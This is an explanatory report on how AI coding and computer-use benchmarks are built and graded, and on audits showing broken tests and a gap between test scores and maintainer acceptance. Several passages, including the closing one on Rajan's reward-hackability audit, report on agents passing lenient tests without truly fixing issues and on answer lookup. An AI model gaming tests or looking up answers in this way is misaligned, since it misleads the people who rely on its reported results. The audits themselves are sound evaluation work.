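# Benchmark Scores and the Reliability of AI Agents in Unattended Work

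## What do headline coding and computer-use scores measure?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them. When a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google releases a new AI model, it usually publishes the share of tasks the model completed on several well-known benchmarks. A headline score is the single success rate that a developer presents for a given benchmark. The best-known coding benchmarks belong to the SWE-bench family, in which an AI system fixes bugs in real software. OSWorld is the usual test of computer use, which means working through a screen, mouse and keyboard as an office worker does.

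Some of the real jobs people give AI systems are unattended, meaning that the result takes effect without a person checking it first. For example, a code change goes live overnight, or a completed form is sent unread. Whether a benchmark score of 80% predicts that four out of five such jobs will turn out well depends on what the benchmark's tasks contain and how they are marked.

### How a SWE-bench task works

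SWE-bench, released in 2023, is built from public records of code fixes on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Users report faults in "issues". A programmer can submit a fix as a "pull request", which the project's maintainers merge if they accept it. SWE-bench uses merged pull requests from 12 projects written in Python, and includes only those that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests, the small programs that run the code and check its results.

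*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes the parts of one of these tasks. The AI system receives the issue text and the repository (the project's whole code) as it stood before the repair. It does not receive the reference fix (the original human change, also called the gold patch) or the hidden tests used to grade its work. It has to produce a patch, a list of lines to add, remove or change.

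The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of hidden tests, and nobody reads the code. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and pass once the fault is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests, or regression tests, passed before the fix and must still pass afterward, to guard against patches that break something else. A patch earns credit only if it passes every test in both groups, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

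One task comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The issue describes a login function that queries the database even when no username is given. The reference fix adds two lines that make the function stop if the username or password is missing. A fail-to-pass test could call the function with no username and check that it makes no database queries, while regression tests confirm that ordinary users can still log in. The tests check behaviour, so a patch that did the same thing with quite different code would also pass.

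To make SWE-bench Verified, published in August 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, and kept 500. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified, citing faulty tests and models that had seen the answers, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. By Scale Labs' count, SWE-Bench Pro has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, and 731 of the tasks are public. Its tasks often require changes to several files, and each comes with written requirements as well as a problem statement.

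Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) present the current edition of the benchmark in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They repaired or discarded 480 of the 731 public tasks and released 642. They also cut the agent off from the internet and grade each patch in a fresh copy of the system. They consider a task valid only if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. A false pass occurs when a grader accepts unacceptable work, and a false fail occurs when it rejects acceptable work.

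### How an OSWorld task works

Each OSWorld task starts on a virtual machine, a simulated computer, running Ubuntu Linux with particular files in place and particular programs open. The AI system gets an instruction in ordinary language, looks at screenshots, and responds with clicks and keystrokes. In an example from *OSWorld*, a review of the benchmark by the research group Epoch AI, the instruction is to duplicate the last two slides of an open presentation. When the system stops or runs out of permitted steps, a script written for that task inspects the state of the machine. In this example, the script could open the saved file and check that the right slides are there in the right order.

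*CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how fast computer-use agents work, reduces the design to an initial desktop state, an instruction and a verifier. Checking the final state allows credit for any route that leads to the right result, but the grade covers only what whoever wrote the script thought to check. If an agent duplicated the slides and damaged another document on the way, a script that opened only the presentation would still award the point.

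Epoch AI found that most OSWorld tasks need fewer than ten steps and take a person a few minutes. Even so, people completed only 72.4% of them in the original study, and the best AI systems of the time completed about 12%. A repaired version of the benchmark, OSWorld-Verified, replaced the original in July 2025, so scores from before and after that date are not directly comparable. Tasks in a separate successor, OSWorld 2.0, take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*.

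### What the percentage counts

A model on its own takes in text and images and produces text. To act, it needs a harness (also called a scaffold), which is software that gives it the task and tools, carries out the actions it requests, returns the results and enforces limits. The model and harness together are called an agent. A headline score always measures the agent, although announcements usually attribute it to the model.

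Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes the organization's own harness, which is simple. The prompt contains the issue, the available tools and a token budget (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The model takes one action, such as running a command or editing a file, sees the output and takes another. It has no internet access, and Epoch AI deletes the project's later history, which would contain the human fix. Epoch AI also leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they do not run reliably on its machines. Such choices can change the score considerably. Brand and Denain cite scores for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, of 23% in one harness and 33.2% in another.

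Most headline scores are single-run success rates, written as pass@1. The agent tries each task once, and the score is the number of passes divided by the number of tasks. If an agent has probability pᵢ of passing task i, its expected score over N tasks is (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N)/N. An agent that always solves the same 80 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 20 therefore has the same expected score, 80%, as an agent with an 80% chance on every task. Some developers average several complete runs. According to Steel.dev, Anthropic averaged five for Claude Mythos Preview on OSWorld-Verified. Averaging reduces the random variation in the score but still does not distinguish between the two agents.

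Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Brand and Denain's breakdown of SWE-bench Verified makes it hard to defend the common view that the benchmark tests software engineering in general. Annotators judged that an experienced engineer would need under 15 minutes for 39% of its 500 tasks, between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%, and more than four hours for only three tasks. About 87% of the tasks are bug fixes, and nearly half come from Django. A high score is therefore good evidence that an agent can fix small, clearly described bugs in popular Python projects, but much weaker evidence that it can design a new feature.

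The way the makers chose the tasks explains much of this. They needed tests to check whether the work was right, so they could use only pull requests that came with tests, and those tend to be small and self-contained. Reviewers then sensibly removed issues with unclear descriptions, since answers to those can't be graded fairly. This also removed the kind of request that an engineer would normally ask someone to clarify.

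Researchers disagree about what threatens a benchmark's validity. Some SWE-bench issues include a suggested fix, which some researchers have called a leaked solution. Brand and Denain reject this description because good bug reports often suggest a fix and many projects ask for one. They seem right about open-source projects, but a company whose tickets are one sentence long can't expect them to give an agent the same help. OSWorld has a comparable problem. Epoch AI found that many of its tasks don't require the graphical interface, and that success often depends on how the agent interprets an ambiguous instruction. Working without the interface and interpreting ambiguous instructions are useful in an office, but they aren't quite the skill with screen and mouse that the score is supposed to measure.

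### Headline scores in late 2026

By early December 2026 the best agents were scoring close to the maximum on the older tests. The SWE-Bench Pro V2 figures below are Dan and colleagues' own. The OSWorld-Verified figures are from August, when Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* reproduced the official table. In Terminal-Bench, now in its fourth version, an agent carries out tasks by typing commands. The Next Web (2026) reported OpenAI's September results on it. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports the most recent figures, which Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. They include scores on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a code change is good enough to merge, and FrontierSWE v2, another coding test.

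| Benchmark | Scores | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Claude Opus 5 99.4%, Claude Fable 5.1 99.1%, GPT-6 Astra 96.9%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 94.9% | Dan and colleagues |
| OSWorld-Verified | Claude Fable 5 86.0%; best agent system 90.2% | Yutori |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | GPT-6 Astra 57.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol 37.3% | The Next Web |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Claude Fable 5.2 49.1%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1% | Franzen |
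| FrontierSWE v2 | Claude Fable 5.2 69.9%, GPT-6 Astra 65.5%, Gemini 4 Carbon 61.2% | Franzen |

OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is in none of these tables. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places it second on a composite of many tests, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon. Scores in the table vary widely even within one family of models. Fable 5.1 resolves 99% of the tasks on one coding benchmark, and its successor resolves 49% on another. Both figures are correct, but a user who wants to predict how many of next month's tickets will go well still has to decide which of them, if either, to use.

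### From a score to one's own tasks

R&D World (2026), in a table compiled from developers' documents in June, lists Claude Fable 5 at 80.0% on the original SWE-Bench Pro. To get from "80% on the benchmark" to "80% of my tasks done properly without supervision", a user has to assume five things:

1. The user's tasks are similar to the benchmark's tasks.
2. The grader passes good work and fails bad work.
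3. The agent worked out its solutions and did not already know them or look them up.
4. An agent that succeeds at a task once will succeed at it again.
5. Every failure costs the same.

Suppose a small company sells monthly subscriptions, and someone files a ticket requesting a fix because customers who cancel mid-month are still billed for the whole month. A manager assigns the ticket to an agent with an 80% benchmark score and goes home. The change goes live overnight, and the company sends the invoices in the morning.

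The ticket does not look much like a SWE-bench task, because it leaves open whether to charge by the day or by the week and what to do about people who paid for a year, and because the code is private and has its own conventions. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested agents on work of this kind, including billing and tax tasks, in codebases licensed from real companies. Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, resolved 38.8% of the tasks, compared with 99.1% of SWE-Bench Pro V2 in the same harness. Real-SWE has only ten tasks and comes from a startup, so the size of the gap is uncertain, and harder tasks or stricter marking may explain part of it. But the result agrees in direction with Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), which found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on Epoch's own work. A score can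 also be too pessimistic if the company's tickets are easier than the benchmark's tasks, for example if most tickets are requests for a new label on a button and the benchmark's tasks require changes that span several files.

The score also depends on the grader's errors. Let q be the true share of good solutions, f the share of bad solutions that the grader passes, and r the share of good ones that it fails. The score is then S = q(1 − r) + (1 − q)f. If S is 80%, a grader that never fails good work but passes a fifth of the bad work implies a true rate of 75%. A grader that never passes bad work but fails a tenth of the good work implies about 89%. A faulty grader can therefore make the score too high or too low, and the tasks that Dan and colleagues repaired included both kinds of fault. For the manager, "properly" means the right amounts on the invoices and presumably also code that the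 next programmer can follow. Hidden tests do not check whether the code is easy to follow.

The fixes for most SWE-bench tasks are public, so a model may have seen them during training (training contamination) or may find them while the test is running (answer lookup). Both raise the score, but neither helps with the ticket, because nobody has published a fix for this company's billing code. General familiarity with a popular framework such as Django is different, because it also helps the agent at work if the company uses Django.

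If every ticket is new and the other assumptions hold, the manager can forecast how many will go well from the average success rate alone. Repeatability matters when a job recurs, for example if the agent itself prepares the invoices every month. It also matters when the manager saw the agent handle a billing ticket well last week and concludes that billing tickets are safe.

A benchmark weights every task equally, whatever the stakes, and a failure has no consequences because the evaluator deletes the virtual machine afterwards. Twenty failures in a hundred tickets might all be crooked buttons, or they might include the one that overcharges every departing customer. A benchmark also gives a zero both to an agent that stopped and reported that the ticket was unclear and to one that guessed a formula and shipped it. The first sets the manager back a day, while the second leads to a morning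 of refunds and apologies. Where mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo, an agent with a much lower score may be good value.

### What benchmarks are good for

Comparing agents requires less of a benchmark than forecasting their performance does. If two agents face the same tasks with the same tools, limits and grader, a broken task that no correct solution can pass lowers both scores, but the difference between them is still informative. Contamination is an exception because one model's training data may contain more of the answers than the other's.

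Comparisons of this sort are also cheap. Aggarwal and colleagues found a set of 50 OSWorld tasks that ranks agents almost exactly as the full set does. With partial credit allowed, GPT-6 Astra at a high-effort setting and Gemini 3.8 Flash at a low one both scored 91.6% on those tasks. Astra cost $0.71 per task and Flash $0.11, or about $36 and $6 for all 50. Few companies could have human experts judge 50 pieces of work for that amount, let alone repeat this for every new model.

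Benchmark results are fairly consistent when the test conditions stay the same. Aggarwal and colleagues measured an average of 90.8% across five runs of GPT-6 Astra at low effort, with a spread of 1.8 points. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, says it checked its own set-up by reproducing the result that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. Outsiders can rerun a benchmark in this way, which they can't do with a customer's testimonial.

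But even comparing models is difficult near the top of the scale. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, the 95% confidence interval is 98.4% to 99.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 98.0% to 99.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, so the full set gives no good reason to prefer one to the other. Dan and colleagues therefore also report scores on a Hard split of 51 tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash is less than five points behind Opus 5 on the full set, but on the Hard split it scores 58.8% and Opus 5 scores 98.0%.

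## Would maintainers accept the code that passes the tests?

Maintainers judge a code change on more than whether it passes the hidden tests. They also consider things such as whether it fits the rest of the project, whether it breaks anything the tests don't cover, and whether other programmers can follow it. The merge rate is the share of proposed changes that a project's maintainers would accept. When an agent's code goes live without review, the merge rate is a better guide to its quality than the test score.

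### A blind review by maintainers

METR (2026), a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured the gap between the two rates on SWE-bench Verified. It recruited four active maintainers by cold email: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). These three projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes that AI agents had written for those issues. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

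Maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, much as they would in a real review. They either accepted a change or asked for revisions and gave their main reason. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written each change, although the style could sometimes reveal this. As concessions to the agents, METR removed leftover debugging files and asked the maintainers to overlook the lack of new tests, since nobody had told the agents to write any. Each maintainer reviewed several models' solutions to the same issue, but METR found no sign that repetition made them harsher or more lenient.

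To find out how strict the maintainers were, METR mixed in 47 human-written reference fixes that the projects had originally merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. Even an agent that produced identical code would therefore fall well short of 100%, so METR divides each model's merge rate by 0.68. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its normalized merge rate is 34/68, or 50%. The automated grader passes every reference fix, so its scores need no adjustment.

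After normalization, the merge rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without normalization, the gap was 34.9 points. If P is the average test score and M the average merge rate before normalization, these gaps give P − M = 34.9 and P − M/0.68 = 24.2, so P ≈ 58% and M ≈ 23%. Out of 100 issues, the agents passed the tests on about 58, and the maintainers would have accepted their work on about 23, or about 33 after normalization.

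Dividing by 0.68 makes sense if the maintainers turned down good AI-written changes as often as good human ones and never accepted bad ones. The 68% comes from a small sample of 47 changes, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%. METR's error estimates don't include this uncertainty. Over that range, the gap would be from 16 to 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognized some of the human fixes, which were already part of their projects. That would have raised the 68% and made the gap look larger than it is.

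Maintainers' fussiness about details does not seem to explain the gap. METR also tried a more lenient standard that counted any change the maintainer rated more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. Around 85% of the human fixes met it, but the models' scores were still roughly half of their test scores.

METR found the gap in all three projects, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest changes, so it is impossible to tell whether the project has unusually high standards or the reviewer was unusually strict.

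### Reasons for rejection

The maintainers could give three main reasons for rejecting a change: it did not properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The reasons varied by model. Maintainers accepted many more changes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also found more that passed the tests without properly fixing the issue. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 issues, compared with 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its changes. Many changes that would previously have failed the tests now passed them, but maintainers rejected them for poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in code quality, where METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

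These reasons matter to different degrees when an agent works unattended. If an agent working on the subscription company's billing code gets the calculation wrong or breaks the login page, the damage is done by morning. If it writes awkward code that charges the right amounts, nothing bad happens until someone has to modify that code, perhaps months later. A merge rate counts both as rejections, so it is too pessimistic a forecast of how many jobs will go visibly wrong overnight, while the test score is too optimistic.

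METR also asked whether the gap is growing. Across all five models, the normalized merge rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score. The standard error was 5.5, so the difference is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at their release, which excluded GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. That result is compatible with anything from a gap that widens by 28 points a year to one that narrows by 20. In scikit-learn alone, the merge rate rose faster than the test score. METR calls its results weak evidence that the merge rate is improving more slowly, and even that may overstate the evidence, because the trend is based on only five models and depends heavily on one of them.

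In an appendix, METR converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant acceptance by the maintainers. Both numbers involve some extrapolation because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, but the maintainers' figure was lower for every model.

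### The acceptance formula

A maintainer might accept a change that fails the hidden tests as well as one that passes them. The overall chance of acceptance therefore has two parts:

P(accept) = P(pass) · P(accept | pass) + P(fail) · P(accept | fail)

The vertical bar means "given that", so P(accept | fail) is the chance that a maintainer would accept a change that failed the tests. In its main analysis, METR sets this to zero by counting every failed change as a rejection without asking a maintainer. The averages above, before normalization, give P(pass) = 0.58 and P(accept | pass) ≈ 0.39, so P(accept) = 0.58 × 0.39 + 0.42 × 0 ≈ 0.23.

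METR checked the assumption by showing maintainers 31 failed changes covering 27 issues. The tests had rejected valid work on only one of the 27 issues, or 3.7%. Using 0.037 instead of zero raises P(accept) only from 0.23 to about 0.24. But METR did not choose the 31 changes at random, and with one case in 27, the true rate could be as high as 19%. OpenAI's February audit also gives reason to suspect that the rate is above 3.7%, because it found tests in the same benchmark that were too narrow.

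At 19%, P(accept) would be about 0.31, and the normalized gap would shrink from 24 points to about 12, so false fails could account for as much as half of the gap. To close it, maintainers would have to accept about 39% of the failed changes, the same proportion as for changes that passed. Passing the tests would then be unrelated to whether a change is acceptable, which is very hard to believe.

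As scores rise, the merge rate depends more on P(accept | pass) and less on the second part of the formula. Claude Opus 5 passes 99.4% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, so its P(fail) there is close to zero and its merge rate is nearly equal to P(accept | pass). The hidden tests do not measure P(accept | pass), so an agent with a nearly perfect score could have a merge rate of 95% or 50%.

### One attempt without feedback

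The agents in this study had one attempt at each issue, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a reviewer comments on it. METR also thinks better prompting could resolve many of the code-quality problems. It therefore does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable changes, or that its figures compare AI with people on equal terms. This is a good reason not to use the merge rate as a measure of ability, but it matters less for unattended work, where nobody comments on a change before it takes effect.

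Unattended agents can still get feedback from software. Many projects run automatic checks on each proposed change, including checks of its style. The maintainers didn't have these checks because METR had loaded the changes into old copies of the projects. At a company, a style checker could send a change back to the agent several times in one night, and the prompt could include the team's written conventions. These measures would probably prevent some of the code-quality rejections. A change that passes every test but doesn't fix the problem is harder for software to catch.

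The newest model in the study is now more than a year old. METR also took the changes from runs in an older Epoch AI harness, which tended to produce lower scores than the developers' own, so subtracting 24 points from a score published in late 2026 would be a mistake. Newer models may write much better code, or they may have improved mainly at passing tests, and finding out which would require a new review.

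The study is also limited to small repairs, with reference fixes that change about 17 lines on average. An earlier comparison by METR looked at much larger changes, averaging over 500 lines, and compared test results with code review by METR's own staff. It covered only 18 tasks and one model, the reviewers were not blinded, and METR does not consider the two sets of results strictly comparable. METR also found that AI tools slowed open-source developers down in early 2025, and it says the gap between test results and code review makes that finding slightly less surprising.

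### FrontierCode 2.0

Asking maintainers to read every change is slow and expensive, especially if the benchmark has to cover each new model. Maintainers can instead write down their standards in advance. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark that Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built this way. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. The agent receives a short description of the job and the project's guidelines on testing and style. Its work is then graded against a list of requirements. Some are blockers, meaning the maintainer would refuse to merge a change that failed them. Others, such as readability, only affect the score.

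The grader uses several kinds of check:

- Hidden tests examine the behaviour of the code. On complex tasks an AI model adapts the tests, so that a valid solution does not fail because it uses a different function name.
- Commands confirm that the project still builds and follows its style rules.
- The grader runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code. They should fail there, because a test that passes on faulty code can't detect the fault.
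- Limits on files and lines catch agents that change more than they need to.
- An AI model reads the code and judges its quality against written instructions.

Each task's author also tries to cheat the grader with a deliberately bad solution, then writes a valid but unusual one to see whether the grader wrongly fails it. Lu and colleagues report a false-pass rate 81% lower than the original SWE-Bench Pro's.

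One of their examples shows how strict a blocker can be. The task was to add a function that prints warnings and use it throughout a C++ project. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly to the error stream. The output matched that of the expected solution, but the change still failed because the warning would be split between two places if someone later changed where the function sends its text. A test of the program's output would not detect this problem. Whether it should stop a merge is debatable, and a small company in a hurry might not care.

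A FrontierCode score can understate an agent's merge rate. A change that fails any blocker gets zero, and a change that clears them all gets the weighted share of the requirements it meets. If an agent clears the blockers on 60 of 100 tasks and earns 80% of the available points on each of those, it scores 48%, even though 60% of its changes are good enough to merge by the benchmark's definition. The 49.1% that Anthropic published for Claude Fable 5.2 therefore implies a merge rate of at least 49.1% on these tasks, and probably a higher one.

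That score is for the current version, which Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced in October. The tasks come from 55% more repositories than in the first version and include 43% more blockers. Compared with version 1.1, the reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines. Cognition also put more emphasis on thoroughness. For example, if a task's description mentions a bug in one part of the code and a related part has the same bug, the agent should find and fix both.

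Descriptions of this kind are closer to an ordinary work ticket than those in some other benchmarks are. Cognition contrasts them with a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task to produce a faster version of a software library. That task's description lists which features to leave out, what the hidden grader will compare and exactly how much faster the result must be. The subscription company's manager probably wouldn't write anything so complete.

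All eight models for which Cognition gives both results scored lower on the new version, and the two leaders lost much less than the rest:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
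| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The best and worst models are about 11 points apart on version 1.1 and about 28 points apart on version 2.0. Users who chose a cheaper model because it was only a few points behind on the old version might want to reconsider. Cognition made the tasks larger and the criteria stricter at the same time, so the table does not show which change hurt the weaker models more.

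Cognition has a commercial interest in the results because SWE-2 is its own model, and its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertises the model's score on version 1.1. But less than two months later, Cognition published a version on which SWE-2's score fell by more than half, which is some evidence that it did not design the benchmark to favor its own model. Outsiders can't check the blockers because Cognition keeps the tasks private so that they don't end up in training data.

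FrontierCode scores may well understate how an agent would do on everyday tickets. The main set in the earlier versions contained only the hardest 100 of 150 tasks. In June, Lu and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. The benchmark's standard is also higher than the one maintainers apply in practice. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged. Cognition's reviewers often found edge cases that the merged change had missed, and one merged change contained a security vulnerability. Some human-written changes that maintainers accepted would presumably fail the benchmark.

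Agents may also do worse at work than on FrontierCode, where they receive written guidelines that many teams have never produced. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that the models run in different harnesses and that each model's published score comes from the reasoning effort setting at which it scored highest. Users can't count on matching that score by choosing the highest setting. Franzen reports that Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort cost an average of $44.70 per task and scored lower than at Xhigh, the next-cheaper setting he mentions, which produced the 49.1%.

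### Senior SWE-Bench

*Senior SWE-Bench* (2026), which Snorkel AI developed with researchers from Princeton and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, also judges code quality. Its 100 tasks come from 12 repositories and include new features, migrations and performance problems. Half of the tasks are private. Snorkel AI publishes a basic solve rate and a "tasteful" solve rate, which requires the correctness and taste of a senior engineer. Claude Opus 5.5 has a basic rate of 61.8% and a tasteful rate of 39.3%. GPT-6 Astra has 60.0% and 36.8%, and Claude Fable 5.1 has 57.9% and 34.7%.

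For all three models the tasteful rate is roughly three fifths of the basic rate. The normalized merge rate in the maintainer study was also a little under three fifths of the test score. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the models, tasks and standards were different. But it suggests that newer models still have a gap between working code and good code.

The programmer Dan Luu, in *Bad benchmarks and evals*, lists Senior SWE-Bench among his examples of flawed benchmarks and complains that people cite it to "prove" that their favourite model is better than other people's. The published results support his complaint, at least for the leading models. One list on Snorkel AI's website shows Fable 5.1, Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all at 34.7%. Because the benchmark has only 100 tasks, each score also has a standard error of up to five points, so Opus 5.5's 4.6-point lead over Fable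 5.1 could easily be due to the choice of tasks.

Comparing one agent's basic rate with its own tasteful rate is safer than comparing two agents, because both rates come from the same tasks. The comparison still depends on whether Snorkel AI's standard of taste matches what maintainers would accept. One way to check would be to show maintainers the same changes without telling them the benchmark's verdict.

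## How often are the benchmark's own tasks and tests wrong?

Programmers wrote the tests in benchmarks such as SWE-bench to check one particular change, not to grade other solutions, so some tests fail correct solutions and others pass incomplete ones. Several audits in 2026 counted these errors, first in coding benchmarks and then in benchmarks for customer service and computer use.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

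In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark, OpenAI examined the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. OpenAI found that 59.4% of the 138 problems had a serious fault in the tests or the description that made the problem extremely difficult or impossible to solve, even for the best model or a human.

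The 59.4% is a share of the 138 problems OpenAI selected and comes to 82 problems, or 16.4% of all 500 in the benchmark. OpenAI selected the 138 because o3 had trouble with them. Problems whose tests reject correct work were bound to be common in that group, since every model has trouble with such problems.

The audit did not cover the other 362 problems, so 16.4% is a minimum. It is probably close to the full share of problems with over-strict tests, because o3 was very unlikely to keep passing tests that reject correct solutions. The audit reveals much less about lenient tests, because they make a problem easy to pass and few such problems would have been among the 138.

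In 2025 Epoch AI described the benchmark's error rate as relatively low. But a 16% error rate matters more as agents improve. If no agent could pass the 82 faulty problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. An agent that scores 40% is far below that limit, but one that scores 80.9% is less than three points below it, and faulty problems could account for most of its failures.

The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In pylint-4551, for example, the task is to change a program that draws diagrams of Python code so that the diagrams show the types programmers have declared for their data. The reference fix adds a function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests begin by importing that function by name, although the issue never mentions it. If a patch that produces correct diagrams has no function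 with that name, the tests crash before they check anything.

In another 18.8% of the problems, the tests checked for something that was not in the description. One example is sympy-18199, which involves a mathematics library's function for finding values of x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. The issue was that the function misses the answer x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. The original pull request also resolved two other issues with the function, and the hidden tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described fault correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. The people who filed these issues would probably have been happy with many of the patches that failed.

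### The audit and repair of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI had told other developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, but in July it published a similar audit of that benchmark, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents that could run the code investigated each of these several times, and a researcher made the final decision, marking 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Five software engineers also reviewed each suspicious task and marked 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

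These percentages describe the whole public set, but they could be too low because neither group looked at the 445 tasks that the filter had cleared. The two counts are also not fully independent, since the engineers could read the automated analysis after forming a first opinion.

In October Dan and colleagues released their repaired version. To find faults, they had an AI agent compare each task's instruction with its tests and reference fix. They also ran four combinations of model and harness on every task and had an AI model judge whether the agent or the task was at fault in each failure. These runs revealed 39 apparently faulty tasks that the comparison had missed, because some faults only appear when a capable agent writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it. Twenty-three engineers then spent 404 hours checking the 200 tasks the two audits flagged, and left 43 unchanged.

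The engineers required each instruction to mention every behaviour the tests checked, without explaining how the reference fix achieved it. They never altered a test to match an instruction. If adding a missing detail to the instruction would have given the solution away, they discarded the task.

They then tested each repair by blind re-implementation. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix, wrote a solution from the new instruction alone. The repair went into the benchmark only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This is a good way to find tests that are still too strict, but it can't find lenient ones, because a correct solution passes those too.

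A final review of the whole set led to many further changes, mostly to the files that control grading. Dan and colleagues count each task once, under its main fault:

| Fault | Repaired | Discarded | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests check something the instruction never states | 119 | 22 | False fail |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 | False fail |
| Grading software or test machine is faulty | 228 | 19 | False fail |
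| Tests miss part of the change | 1 | 33 | False pass |
| Instruction gives away the solution | 18 | 4 | Task too easy |
| Miscellaneous | 15 | 6 | None or unclear |
| Total | 391 | 89 | |

The total of 480 is two thirds of the public tasks, but not all of those tasks were broken. Many changes in the third row only stopped a script from running all of a project's tests, which could exhaust the machine's memory or time, when only a few of the tests counted. The 15 miscellaneous repairs were rewordings that fixed no defect. Excluding those two rows leaves 212 tasks, or 29% of the original 731, which is close to OpenAI's estimate.

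One task from vuls, a program that scans computers for security weaknesses, needed only a small repair. The instruction said to use the name of an application's folder if its proper name was unreadable. Agents reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample". Once the instruction said to remove the ".app" ending, all five systems that Dan and colleagues tried solved the task, which none had solved before. The 27 tasks with repaired instructions include 18 that every earlier combination of model and harness had failed. All the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18, so the old scores understated what agents could do on these tasks.

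The repaired instructions are fairer to the agent but less like ordinary work tickets. If a manager wanted "Sample" and the agent delivers "Sample.app", the result is still wrong for the manager, even if the agent interpreted the request reasonably.

### Lenient tests after the repair

Of the 480 tasks, 403 had faults that make correct solutions fail, while only 56 had tests that were too lenient or instructions that gave too much away. The engineers discarded most tasks with lenient tests rather than writing new tests for them. In one discarded task, from a program called flipt, the tests for a new cache covered only its error cases, so a cache that never stored anything would have passed.

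Some tests in the new version still accept wrong fixes. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had an AI model deliberately write wrong fixes for 100 of the version's 642 tasks, and the tests accepted at least one wrong fix on 23 of those 100 tasks. AI models judged which fixes were wrong. The count is a minimum because the model writing the fixes had few attempts.

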